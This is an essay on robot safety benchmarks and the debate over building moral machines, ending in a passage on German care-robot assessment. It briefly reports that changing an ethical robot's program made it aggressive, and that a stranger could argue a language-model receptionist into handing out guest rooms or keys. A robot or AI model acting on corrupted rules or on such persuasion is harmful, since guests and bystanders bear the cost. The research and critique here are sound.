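The scores fall as the task gets closer to what a robot does. The leading models could identify from a description that a child with a pill is at risk of poisoning. They were worse at judging what an action would change, and worst at relating a picture to a robot's own body. In that last test, a model might have to point to the objects a robot can carry if each of its arms can lift 10 kilograms. Most errors concerned the shape and type of the gripper. The small, fast models that could run on a robot generally did worse than the large ones. Longer reasoning before the answer improved the results for models of all sizes, but a robot does not always have time for it.

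In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models. In these systems one model plans and sends commands, which another turns into movements. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses tasks that break its limits, triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, withholds tasks that the movement model probably cannot do, and asks a human when an instruction is unclear. This test is closer to practice than a question about a picture because the right answer is a command to the robot.

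*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's new planning model stops a humanoid when someone is nearby and lets it resume work only when the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's safest robotics model to date on tests of safety limits and human proximity. These are the developer's claims about its own product. The company's more cautious model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model in safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport, and calls for discretion before putting it into public environments.

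### From test scores to moving robots

A model can recognise a danger and still respond too late. Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds on a test of finding the exact moment when something happens in a video, such as a cup becoming full. A person walking at normal speed covers more than a metre in that time. For this reason, robots do not rely on the language model alone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes semantic reasoning as one layer above simpler systems for tasks such as collision avoidance. A good score on semantic reasoning does not show that a robot will stop in time, and collision avoidance does not prevent harms that involve no collision, such as handing hot coffee to a toddler.

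Researchers can't put toddlers at risk to test a robot, but they can generate video of what might happen. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a video model to predict how robot programs would behave, including in unsafe situations, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 runs on real robots. Such a simulator lets researchers run many dangerous trials without endangering anyone, but the results are only as reliable as its predictions of details such as how a cup slips or a child turns round.

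Even a real robot that passed every test would have been tested only in particular places. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions but neither certifies a whole robot nor determines what that robot may do at a given site. *ARC* promotes its own scheme to fill this gap, but the argument doesn't depend on that scheme. A station, for example, has a combination of glass doors, suitcases and drunk people that no benchmark reproduces.

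Physical tests remain few and small. *LEASH* (2026) tested a safety system for robots controlled by language models, with 3,312 runs in simulation and 143 on a real arm. The arm was fixed to a table and did each task once per set-up. Only three models were tested both in simulation and on the arm. GPT-6 Luna completed the simulated runs, but it moved the real arm so unpredictably in preliminary trials that the researchers excluded it from the physical tests to protect the operators.

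## The case for and against building moral machines

Passing such tests would not settle whether a robot should reason about morality at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the robot ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) rejected every reason researchers had given for building such machines and called for a moratorium on selling them. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. Its eight contributors often disagree with one another, but all think the research is worthwhile. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2021) defended moral machines for some tasks but not for others.

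Both camps want robots to be safe, so neither objects to what Moor calls implicit ethical agents, machines with safety precautions built into their design. They disagree about robots that reason morally without live input from a person. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think ordinary safety engineering would do the useful part of what such reasoning is meant to do, through sensors, fixed limits and sensible choices about where to use a machine. Their opponents think safety engineering would not be enough to do all of it.

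Two imaginary hotel robots help to test who is right. One is a cabinet on wheels that takes towels and drinks to guests' rooms. The other is a humanoid receptionist that checks guests in and answers their questions using a language model.

### Inevitability

The argument that moral machines are inevitable goes as follows:

1. Companies will put more autonomous robots into hospitals, care homes and other places where mistakes can do serious harm.
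2. Robots in such places will have to make moral decisions.
3. Someone will therefore have to build robots that can make them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept the first premise but not the second, because a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home must be well trained, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, a program that analyses the speech and breathing of emergency callers and estimates the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator makes the decision. They also think some researchers define a moral situation too broadly. Matthias Scheutz argued that any everyday situation can become one if a robot could harm someone by acting or by failing to act. They reply that if leaked personal data counts as harm, every internet-connected kettle would need moral reasoning.

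Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs no moral reasoning, but it doesn't follow that no machine does. Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, distinguishes machines that do part of a person's job, as Corti does for the operator, from machines that take over the whole job. If a job calls for moral judgement when a person does it, a machine that takes over the whole job either takes over the judgement too or does the job without it. This argument is better than the original because it leaves people free to automate less. Winfield, another co-author, agrees with the critics that machines that reason explicitly about ethics are not inevitable.

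A hotel decides how much to automate. Carrying towels takes little moral judgement, so ordinary safety engineering is enough for a delivery robot. A robot receptionist's job takes more. Suppose a man says his wife is not answering her phone and asks to be let into her room. He may be worried about her, or she may be hiding from him. If a night manager is on duty, the robot only has to fetch the manager. It needs moral judgement of its own only if the hotel has chosen not to have a manager on duty.

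### Preventing harm

Supporters of moral machines also argue that robots need moral competence to avoid doing harm, because they can hurt people and will meet situations that no designer foresaw. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or restricting their use. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They add that unpredictability is not dangerous in itself. AlphaGo was unpredictable, but it could only play Go. They conclude that if the aim is only to prevent harm, manufacturers should call the product a safe robot, because the word "moral" encourages people to believe that the robot cares about them.

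Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case:

- Doing nothing would allow harm, as when someone falls into a river. A safe robot will not push her in, but it will not pull her out either.
- One person's safety competes with another's, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses his pills.

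Even then, they add, a robot needs moral judgement only if handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, gives an example of the third case. A very weak patient of sound mind decides to stop eating, but her care robot keeps feeding her. The robot is safe because it never injures her, but many people would think it is doing something terrible.

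These cases show that there is more to ethics than safety, but the robot may not need to do the moral reasoning itself. A designer could write a rule that if a patient refuses food, the robot must stop feeding them and call a nurse. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, makes this point against his own side. He argues that a care robot with a limited job can follow rules of the form "if the facts are these, do this", and that only its programmers need to know the principles behind them. In his view, robots will need their own moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move about freely.

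Cases of the second kind seem harder to settle by rule, and Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on the example of self-driving cars that must choose whom to hit. But Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no machine could reliably perceive such a choice in real traffic, let alone make it, and that the trolley problem should not influence how engineers design cars. A critic of Winfield's rescue experiment had likewise argued that the robot that let both "people" fall into the hole needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan are right that a robot can reach the limit of its capabilities and still have to choose, but neither side has answered the empirical question of how often this will happen outside a laboratory.

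It will seldom happen to the delivery robot. If a guest has collapsed in the corridor, a robot built only to avoid collisions will drive around them, which is a failure of the first kind. A rule to call reception whenever a person is lying on the floor would prevent this. The difficult part is perceptual, because the robot has to tell a person from a pile of laundry.

Safety engineering alone is not enough for a robot receptionist. A guest paying her bill might mention that she will not be needing her things any more. The hotel can tell the robot to fetch a colleague if a guest seems to be in danger, but the robot must first notice that this remark could be a sign of danger. No sensor does that, and nobody can list every such remark beforehand. The robot needs some sensitivity to what matters morally, even if a person then decides what to do.

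### Public trust

The argument from trust is that people will be more willing to let machines act for them if the machines have moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public would be trusting. Trust in the algorithm requires opening it to scrutiny, trust in the designers requires a code of conduct, and trust in the development process requires standards and certificates. None of these requires a robot to reason about ethics. They also think it inconsistent to argue that robots are too unpredictable to program in advance and then ask people to trust those robots.

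Rosas answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that the risky kind of unpredictability comes from a robot that understands the world but has no moral guidance, so giving it guidance is a way to earn trust. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, think a machine will be easier to trust if it can cite its principle and applies it consistently.

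Winfield is sceptical, and notes that nobody has tested the claim in field trials. He imagines an old woman who can ask her care robot why it has just done something, or what it would do if she fell. If the robot consistently behaves as she expects, she may trust it, but he doubts that its ethics would have much to do with this. He seems to be right, at least about the delivery robot. Guests will trust it if it stops when they step in front of it and doesn't open its lid for the wrong person, and ordinary engineering can achieve both. The receptionist robot's fluent explanations, however, might lead guests to trust it more than they should. Independent checks of what it does with their data would be a better reason to rely on it.

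### Preventing immoral use

In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar persuades his care robot to help him break into houses. One argument for moral machines is that a robot able to judge people's requests would refuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that such a robot would restrict people's freedom and that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They describe a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its built-in breathalyser detects the alcohol and prevents the engine from starting. In a milder example, an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine.

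Poulsen and colleagues give several answers. Poulsen would not make the breathalyser a moral agent, because it might choose something harmful when faced with a dilemma. He wants robots to have only "limited moral freedom", meaning they may adapt to a person's values within situations that designers have fixed in advance, but never at the expense of safety. For example, an autonomous wheelchair could let an impatient user steer but take back control if he is about to hit someone. In the wine case, the Andersons would have the robot weigh respect for the man's wishes against the duty to prevent harm, with his doctor's instructions as an important factor.

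Erica Neely calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines, because people can misuse almost anything. She thinks the answer to the wine question depends on what the robot is for. If the man has accepted a robot that looks after his health, it should probably refuse. If the robot is just an extra pair of hands, it should bring the wine, just as a grabbing tool picks up whatever its user points it at. Even a health robot might do better to bring the wine if the patient is dying, because his comfort then matters more than protecting his liver.

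The delivery robot is there only to fetch and carry, so it should bring an adult guest a fourth bottle without comment. The hotel must not serve alcohol to children, but it can check ages when guests order. The robot receptionist is a more tempting target for misuse because a stranger may try to talk it into giving him a guest's room number or a spare key. Ordinary engineering, such as a lock that opens only for a registered guest, prevents this better than moral reasoning would, because a clever stranger can argue to a language model that his case is an exception.

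### Better decisions than people

Some researchers have claimed that machines could be morally better than humans. James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but a robot could, and the philosopher Eric Dietrich has suggested leaving the planet to machines that would improve on us. The reasoning is that people decide badly when they are tired, angry, biased or self-interested, and a machine need not be any of these.

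Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that the case for moral machines rests on a weak premise, that anyone could tell which decisions are better. If a driverless car goes over a cliff and kills its passenger to save five people in another car, we can't check the decision against a result, as we can in chess. Consistency is a virtue only if the decision is right, and if a machine discovered a moral truth unknown to us, we would have to take it on faith. They add that emotions may be necessary for moral judgement.

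The Andersons accept part of this in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues. They would not let a machine act on its own where people disagree about what is right. But they point out that most dilemmas are not about life and death. Their care robot has to keep weighing duties such as reminding a patient to take her medicine, respecting her wishes and charging its own battery in time to be useful. Ethicists agree on many of these cases. The Andersons also think a robot should recognise people's feelings but is better off without its own, since feelings can carry people away.

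The Andersons' reply works for modest claims. Nobody needs a complete moral theory to check whether a receptionist quotes higher prices to guests with foreign accents, and a machine might treat those guests more fairly than a prejudiced clerk would. It might also do worse if it has learned from such clerks. The delivery robot can be impartial without moral reasoning by filling orders first come, first served. Fixed prices and refund rules would make most of the receptionist's decisions impartial too. But perfect consistency would be unkind to a guest who missed his booking because his father had died. Someone has to see that he deserves an exception, though a human manager could grant it the next morning without harm.

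### A better understanding of ethics

The last reason for building moral machines is that programming a moral theory forces people to make it precise, which teaches them about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details, emotions and evolutionary history all influence people's moral judgements, so a programmed theory tells us little about human morality.

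This is a fair criticism of the idea that moral machines would explain human psychology. It does not address the claim that they could improve ethical theory, which concerns how people should reason. The Andersons, in Poulsen and colleagues, expect the work to reveal inconsistencies and to bring out principles that ethicists follow but have not stated. They also think that people judge more fairly when they ask how a machine should treat them. They compare this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Winfield sees the scientific question of whether anyone can model moral behaviour on a computer as the main reason to do the research.

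Safety engineering is no substitute here, because it aims to make a product safe rather than to improve a theory. But the goal of improving a theory supports laboratory experiments and gives a hotel no reason to buy either robot.

### The loss of moral skill

Aristotle thought that people learn to judge well by practice and that doing so is part of a good life. The philosopher Shannon Vallor infers that people who hand moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this to argue that even a machine with better judgement than ours might not be worth consulting.

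Poulsen compares the worry about moral deskilling to Socrates' warning that writing would make people forgetful, and says that people will keep their moral skills as long as they deal with one another. But this reply doesn't account for how much practice people get, which also matters. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously. They say a single moral machine in a laboratory would not deskill anyone, but widespread use might, so people should be careful about which tasks they hand over and how often, especially in care work.

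Philosophers have recently returned to the subject because of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 papers by professional philosophers and found concerns about dependence on agents and about "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing that a situation has a moral side. In their example, an agent that adds a feature to an app also settles how long the app keeps personal data. If a developer simply approves the work, perhaps nobody has made that choice deliberately. Long reliance on agents could plausibly make developers worse at noticing such things, but this effect has not yet been measured, and Cheong and colleagues leave the question to future research.

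The robot receptionist could take away many occasions for moral practice, whereas the delivery robot takes away few. If the receptionist deals with every guest who is merely upset, the night manager will meet only the desperate ones, and will have had less practice to prepare her for them. Safety engineering cannot prevent this, but a receptionist that followed fixed rules without any moral reasoning would deprive her of the same practice. The worry is therefore a reason not to hand too much of a job to any machine, whether or not it can reason morally. Cheong and colleagues recommend that programmers decide in advance which choices the machine must refer to a human, which would also help the hotel.

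### Turning a helpful robot to harm

To protect someone, a robot has to predict what would hurt her, and a robot meant to hurt her could use the same prediction. In 2018, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed that a trivial change to an ethical robot's program was enough to make it competitive or aggressive, as Winfield reports in Poulsen and colleagues. He considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable to criminal tampering, because their moral rules may occupy only a small part of the program and the consequences of corrupting them are so serious.

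Poulsen points out that people could misuse almost any new technology and thinks this is no reason to stop the research. That is reasonable for laboratory research, but a hotel robot has to work among strangers. The damage a corrupted robot could do depends on what else limits it. If a separate device caps the delivery robot's speed and stops it on contact, changing its moral rules will not make it very dangerous. The robot receptionist might do more harm with words. A program that can tell when a guest is lonely or confused, so as to be kind to him, could also pick him out as someone to cheat. Both robots need ordinary safety and security engineering, and giving them moral reasoning adds to that work.

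Winfield and colleagues list four risks of ethical machines that Stephen Cave and others identified in 2019. The machines might be corrupted, crowd out other value systems, turn out to be moral patients, or weaken people's moral agency.

### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want policymakers to stop companies from selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills" while academics continue to study the issues. They also argue that machine ethicists now bear the burden of proof and must come up with better reasons for building moral machines.

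Winfield replied in Poulsen and colleagues that the proposal was premature because nobody had begun to develop explicitly ethical robots for sale. That reply is weaker now that developers write constitutions for robots. The proposal's wording is a bigger problem, because a company could keep the moral reasoning and drop the claim, for instance by selling its robot receptionist as "guest-friendly". That would address the complaint that the word "moral" misleads people, but it would not protect anyone from the robot's decisions. A ban on the reasoning itself would need a clear line between following built-in rules and reasoning from principles, and Formosa and Ryan admit that there are marginal cases.

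Formosa and Ryan would decide case by case, considering the machine, its setting and its purpose. Winfield and colleagues suggest a way to check a particular machine. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives would examine its ethical rules, or the cases from which it learned them. The machine would log every ethical decision, and people would review them all during a probationary period. After that, they would investigate only accidents and near misses. For the receptionist, reviewers would first have to separate the ethical decisions from thousands of routine remarks about matters such as breakfast.

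In hotels, critics of moral machines have the stronger argument on the burden of proof. The case for building a moral machine is strongest when the machine has to act before any person can, and in a hotel there is usually time to call someone. A robot receptionist would still need to recognise when to call.

### Contesting a machine's decisions

If companies do sell machines that make moral decisions, the people affected need a way to challenge them. Aijaz, in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes five grounds for doing so. Suppose a humanoid receptionist refuses to check in a man with a speech impairment because it wrongly classifies him as drunk from his slurred speech.

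| Ground | What is wrong with the decision | The guest's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | It violates a defensible moral theory, principle or standard | The robot treated a disabled man worse than other guests |
| Epistemological | It rests on false, missing or biased information | He was sober, and the robot had learned from too few voices like his |
| Explainable | Nobody can find out the reasons for it | The robot said only that it could not complete the check-in |
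| Empirical | It has unintended results in practice | A rule meant to keep the hotel quiet left him on the street at midnight |
| Evaluative | People cannot correct or override it | No member of staff was able to reverse the refusal |

Anyone making a complaint must also consider how far the effects reach, from the individual and those nearby to society and the whole world, and the product's stage, from first concept to redesign. They can score each of these factors to show how urgent the case is, but Aijaz sets no fixed scale, so the guest and the hotel could score the same refusal very differently.

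Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important, because a human's decision should take precedence over the machine's. It is also the only ground that could get the guest a room that night. The others help him afterwards, and only if the hotel has kept a record of what the robot heard and did. Safety engineering already provides one kind of override, the emergency stop, which would be enough if a delivery robot had pinned someone against a wall. But stopping a robot receptionist does not help a guest it has turned away, who needs a person with the authority to give him a room.

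Aijaz acknowledges that people usually contest a machine only after its release, when it may already have made millions of decisions. Their legal options are often unclear, and one person's complaint tends to get attention only when the problem affects a whole community. In an emergency, there may be no time to object.

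## Positions in the German-speaking debate

German-speaking authors disagree about moral machines as widely as English-speaking authors, often for the same reasons. A 2018 issue of APuZ, a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, carried essays by Catrin Misselhorn and Oliver Bendel. Misselhorn discusses whether machines can act morally and whether they should. Bendel describes machine ethics as a discipline that designs things, unlike the older branches of applied ethics, which reflect on them. Other authors think it is a mistake to start with moral machines. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin denies that machines have reasons for anything they do, and researchers in technology assessment ask about a robot's purpose before its morals.

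### Bendel on simple moral machines

When Bendel began to write about machine ethics, companies were already running chatbots that could end up in morally serious conversations. In ict's *Über gute und böse Maschinen* (2013), he reports a test by one of his students, who asked the chatbots on company websites whether he should kill himself and told them he wanted to kill people. Most gave angry replies, did not understand him or answered in riddles. Only one gave a seemingly suitable answer to the question about suicide, referring the student to a helpline, but it was a national line that his invented character could not use.

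A designer can improve a chatbot's response to despair without settling whether the chatbot understands despair. Bendel wants machine ethics to do this kind of work. In *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* (Bendel, 2019), he argues that machine ethics does not deserve the name if it is never tried out on anything concrete. His own machines, such as the vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, have few choices to make and work in surroundings their designers can largely foresee. They have only proxy morality, since the rules they carry out come from people. Bendel thinks machines will never become self-aware.

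If a machine with proxy morality does something wrong, we can ask who wrote the rule it followed and why. The idea of proxy morality fits less well once a machine forms its own rules. In *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, a set of written answers to a committee of the German parliament, Bendel (2016) warned that a self-learning system can fall into bad company and draw the wrong conclusions. He suggested higher-level rules to prevent the worst results. A robot that has gone wrong in this way still has no responsibility, but nobody gave it the rule it follows, so it is hard to say whose proxy it is.

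Bendel distinguishes between studying a machine and using it. He supports a ban on the use of combat robots, for example, but not on research into them. In *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse*, Straumann (2016) quotes him as saying that cars are not really suitable for practical machine ethics, at least where human lives are at stake. He works instead on how cars can avoid hitting animals. He told the committee that counting the potential victims and choosing the smallest number is not always the best solution. For decisions about people, he recommended that the machine make a proposal and a person then decide. If a security robot in a shopping centre reported that a man had been sitting by the fountain for three hours, a guard would decide whether to ask him to leave.

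This procedure takes time, which a car does not have when a child runs into the road. Even without moral rules, the car's program determines whether it brakes or swerves, and that has moral consequences. Bendel recognized the difficulty in 2013, when he wrote that anyone who permits fully autonomous machines must either restrict them, which he called a contradiction in itself, or tame them by means of morality. His later advice is mostly to restrict them. That works well for a cleaning robot, which can stop whenever a situation is unclear, but much less well in traffic.

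Karsten Weber objects more fundamentally that autonomy and morality are things people ascribe to machines, and he considers machine ethics pointless as a concept. Bendel compares such objections to the attacks on early AI research. He thinks those critics overlooked that researchers may be speaking metaphorically or describing what they hope to build. This is a fair defence of the field's name, but it gives less support to his suggestion to the committee that autonomous systems are, in a manner of speaking, new and peculiar subjects of morality. Even if that suggestion is false, a chatbot that gives the right helpline number is useful.

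### Misselhorn's guidelines and care system

Misselhorn (2018), in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik*, introduces machine ethics as a new discipline between philosophy, computer science and robotics. She thinks that machines can be moral agents in a limited, functional sense, but she does not infer that people should build them wherever they can. The need for them arises only where people choose to use autonomous machines, so we should first decide whether we want such machines there at all. She draws three guidelines from the debate:

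1. Moral machines should promote people's autonomy and not interfere with it.
2. Artificial systems should not make decisions about the life and death of human beings.
3. People must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

The first guideline counts against machines that supervise people for their own good. Misselhorn's example is a camera system in Amazon's delivery vans that warns drivers when they speed or seem distracted. Amazon also uses the data to evaluate drivers, who may lose their jobs as a result. Drivers sometimes have a good reason for breaking a rule, which the cameras cannot take into account.

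Misselhorn's argument for the second guideline depends on the difference between a person's choice and a general rule. Someone in an emergency may save a child rather than an old man, but a law that programmed every car to do the same would discriminate by age. A car that optimised the outcome of accidents would also need a formula for whom to injure, which she compares to defining legitimate targets for a weapon. She thinks that having the car choose at random would fail to respect the unique value of each life.

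The third guideline follows from Misselhorn's view that functional agents cannot be responsible. She also offers a deeper reason, which she takes from Kant. Morality can be understood as a practice in which people make claims on one another and answer them with reasons. A machine cannot really take part in this practice, so handing it moral decisions might violate the practice even if this happened too rarely to weaken anyone's moral skills. Because many such questions are still open, she considers van Wynsberghe and Robbins's moratorium on selling moral machines at least reasonable for now.

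Misselhorn nevertheless sees a use for them in the care of old people. People disagree about values, and John Rawls argued that this is the normal result of free people using their reason. She concludes that a robot whose decisions affect only its user can follow that user's values, whereas a robot in public, whose decisions affect other people's vital interests, should follow generally binding laws. She has therefore designed, on paper, a software module for home care that learns how its user weighs values such as privacy and health, first through initial training and then through constant interaction.

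Misselhorn compares a care system to a prosthesis or an extended "moral arm", because it acts on the user's standards where the user's body no longer can. For example, of two people who live alone and are afraid of falling, one might want the system to call her daughter if she has not moved for ten minutes, while the other hates being watched and would prefer it to wait for an hour. The system would suit only people who can still make basic decisions about their lives. Misselhorn adds that nobody should receive care from a robot against their will, and that the technology must not leave people lonely.

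The care system is hard to reconcile with the second guideline. If the man who wants privacy has a stroke, waiting an hour may kill him. Misselhorn could answer that the man made the decision and the system only carried it out. This is convincing if he chose the hour knowing the risk, but much less so if the system inferred it from his irritation at earlier calls, which may have had another cause. The system should probably learn minor preferences from behaviour but ask about any that could endanger the user.

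The guideline is also difficult to apply to ordinary service robots. A hospital transport robot might receive orders for medicine from two wards and go to the nearer one first. If a patient on the other ward died as a result, the choice of route would have been a life-and-death decision, although the programmers considered only distance. Misselhorn recognizes that setting technical parameters can involve hidden moral decisions. A strict reading of her guideline would keep the robot out of the hospital. A more practical reading would forbid robots to choose between people's lives and require staff to mark urgent orders so that the robot doesn't have to make such a choice.

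### Digital humanism

Nida-Rümelin, who was also Germany's minister of state for culture, rejects the idea of a functional moral agent altogether. He and the writer Nathalie Weidenfeld set out their position in *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018). They want people to use digital technology to improve human life, but they deny both that machines are like persons and that persons are a kind of machine. Their case against machine judgement goes roughly as follows:

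1. To judge or act is to be guided by reasons, which a person can weigh up and give to others.
2. Weighing reasons is not a matter of following an algorithm.
3. Computers only carry out algorithms.
4. A computer can therefore simulate judgement but does not judge, and it cannot be responsible for anything.

They support the second step by appealing to results in mathematical logic from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of a certain strength leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. Alonzo Church showed that no algorithm can determine, for every formula of elementary logic, whether it is valid. They argue that if even logic and mathematics go beyond algorithms, practical reasoning surely does too.

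The appeal to Church's result is the weakest part of the argument. The result means that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case, but nobody has shown that people can do so either. Logicians made the same reply to similar earlier arguments by John Lucas and Roger Penrose. A program can also use rules of thumb that are usually right and sometimes wrong, as people do. The conclusion about responsibility can rest instead on Sparrow's simpler point that a machine has no life of its own in which it must answer for what it did.

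Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also object to treating ethics as optimisation, because one person's gain does not make up for another person's loss. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), for example, two cars sink in a river, and a robot saves a policeman rather than a girl because it calculates that his chance of survival is 45% and hers only 11%. The policeman never forgives it. Many people share his reaction, even though a human rescuer might also swim to the person he was more likely to save. The robot's choice is disturbing because the robot seems to treat the percentages as all that matters.

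German law and policy also limit such calculations. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. In 2017 the transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that cars must not select victims by age, sex or other personal features and that nobody may offset victims against one another. But the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Bendel complained that the commission had included an auxiliary bishop but no machine ethicist.

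The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises parliament and the government, took a view close to digital humanism in *Mensch und Maschine* (2023). The Council holds that AI systems have no practical reason, do not act in the proper sense and cannot bear responsibility. Nida-Rümelin was one of the Council's deputy chairs at the time, so the report does not count as separate support for his position. It covers medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, but service robots are not among its main subjects.

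The Council judges a machine by whether it expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's ability to direct their own lives and answer for what they do. It holds that AI should expand authorship and must not replace human beings. It also notes that handing over a task can affect groups differently. If a railway company replaced its night staff with a robot, a student who needed a ticket at three in the morning would benefit, but a traveller who could not hear the robot or needed someone to bend a rule would lose something. Applying the test therefore requires deciding whose authorship counts for more, and the Council gives no general formula for this.

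### Loh and Capurro on subjects and objects

Nida-Rümelin relies on a sharp line between persons, who act, and things, which people use. Janina Loh has come to question this line, but Loh's 2017 article still draws one, using the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between four kinds of autonomy. Personal autonomy is the ability to set one's own values and goals, and moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's principles. Rational autonomy means acting on the weightiest reasons, and agential autonomy means behaving in a way that outside causes do not completely determine. People have all four. Loh thinks machines can, for the foreseeable future, have only functional equivalents of the last two.

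Even in 2017, Loh treated the difference partly as one of degree. On the view Loh describes there, it matters little whether an agent got its reasons from parents or programmers. Loh suggests that we could see programming as a hard form of education and education as a very soft form of programming. The comparison leaves out that a child can later ask whether the education was any good. Moral autonomy, in Darwall's sense, consists in this ability.

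Loh also proposes that we might attribute intrinsic value to everything that can learn, and calls this position "mathenocentrism", after a Greek word for learning. In the article, learning requires at least an algorithm that can produce different results from the same input. Many learning programs do not meet this condition, because they always produce the same result from the same data. It is also unclear why the ability to learn should give anything intrinsic value. A spam filter learns, but nothing can go well or badly for it. If a manufacturer switched off a robot's ability to learn before selling it, the robot would, on this view, lose its intrinsic value.

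In a 2019 book, Loh takes more seriously the approaches that give up the division between subjects and objects, including the relational views of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. Loh shares their suspicion of defining a moral subject by a list of abilities, such as reason and autonomy. In these approaches, agency arises between people and things as they interact. For instance, a blind traveller and a guide robot might together find a platform that neither would have found alone.

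Under the relational approach, responsibility might disappear along with the subject. If the traveller ends up on the tracks, someone has to answer for it, and "the relation between them" cannot. Loh partly answers this with the idea of a responsibility network, in which everyone involved is responsible to the extent that they have the necessary abilities. Present-day machines have hardly any of these abilities, so nearly all the responsibility falls on people. This result is sensible, but Loh reaches it by assessing who has which abilities, which requires the kind of list that the relational approach was meant to avoid.

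Loh compares a robot that only sets the table and loads the dishwasher with a household robot that also works in the garden, gives foot massages and advises on clothes. The second robot serves more purposes, so it needs much more freedom to adapt to its users' values within a fixed moral framework. Makers often present humanoids as general-purpose machines. If Loh is right, such machines are harder to equip with morality than the single-purpose machines that Bendel prefers.

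Rafael Capurro, who came to robots from information ethics, thinks the division between subject and object belongs to a particular culture and period. In an interview reprinted by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), he says that modern Europeans came to see themselves as subjects and everything else as objects to study and use. He thinks this made modern science possible, and also the conquest and exploitation of other peoples. He argues that digital networks are now changing how people see themselves, so that they become "networked subjects and objects".

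In his work on robots, Capurro asks how people want to live with them and what people's reactions to them reveal about their culture. He and the Japanese scholar Makoto Nakada have compared how people in Japan and Europe think about robots. Capurro also led the writing of the final report of Ethicbots, a European project. Its team examined cases including military robots, robot companions and a robotic cleaning system, and made separate recommendations for each.

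Critics can object that learning how a culture sees robots does not tell anyone how to treat people. If museum visitors in one country accept a robot that films them and those in another do not, the operator still has to decide whether filming is right. Capurro does not claim that custom settles the question. He defines ethics as the discipline that questions existing morality, and he says that it relieves nobody of responsibility for a decision. He also calls for worldwide rules of fair play for digital networks. But he himself says that "thinking takes time," and his approach offers little help to an engineer who must choose a setting quickly.

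### Technology assessment and robots in care

Technology assessment studies the intended and unintended consequences of new technology, usually to advise politicians. In Germany, the field dealt with robots long before most philosophers took an interest in them. An interdisciplinary group led by the computer scientist Thomas Christaller published a large study in 2001. One of its 16 recommendations was that people must know when a robot can make some decisions itself and must agree to this, expressly or tacitly. In medicine and care, a refusal should count as a veto. The group wanted care homes to use robots only as tools or technical assistants.

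From about 2011, Michael Decker, Rüdiger Dillmann and colleagues applied this approach to service robots. They brought together engineering, economics, law, ethics and psychology, and took the person who uses or works with the robot as their common point of reference. That person may use the robot as a tool, as a farmer uses a harvesting machine, or may be acted on by it, as a patient can be. An assessment in this style asks whether the robot can do the job, whether it is worth the money, whether the law allows it and whether its purpose justifies replacing a person, none of which requires a theory of moral agency.

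In the WiMi-Care project, researchers tested a driverless transport vehicle and a robot that offered drinks in a German care home for 14 days. The vehicle considerably reduced the burden on the staff. Residents were willing to let the drinks robot address them and to take a glass of water from it, and people with mild or moderate dementia got on particularly well with it. But the residents never commented seriously on whether they wanted such machines in their home. Although the trial is good evidence that the robots could do the work, it is weak evidence of what living with them would be like. In interviews for a different study, more than half of the older people approved of service robots in general, but older people also said they feared ending up alone with a robot.

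The veto assumes that a patient can understand the robot and refuse it, but critics soon noticed that someone with severe dementia may not be able to. In 2006, Robert and Linda Sparrow made a broader objection to research on old age. They thought it tended to treat older people as a problem for experts to solve, and to neglect what older people wanted in favour of whatever had a technical solution.

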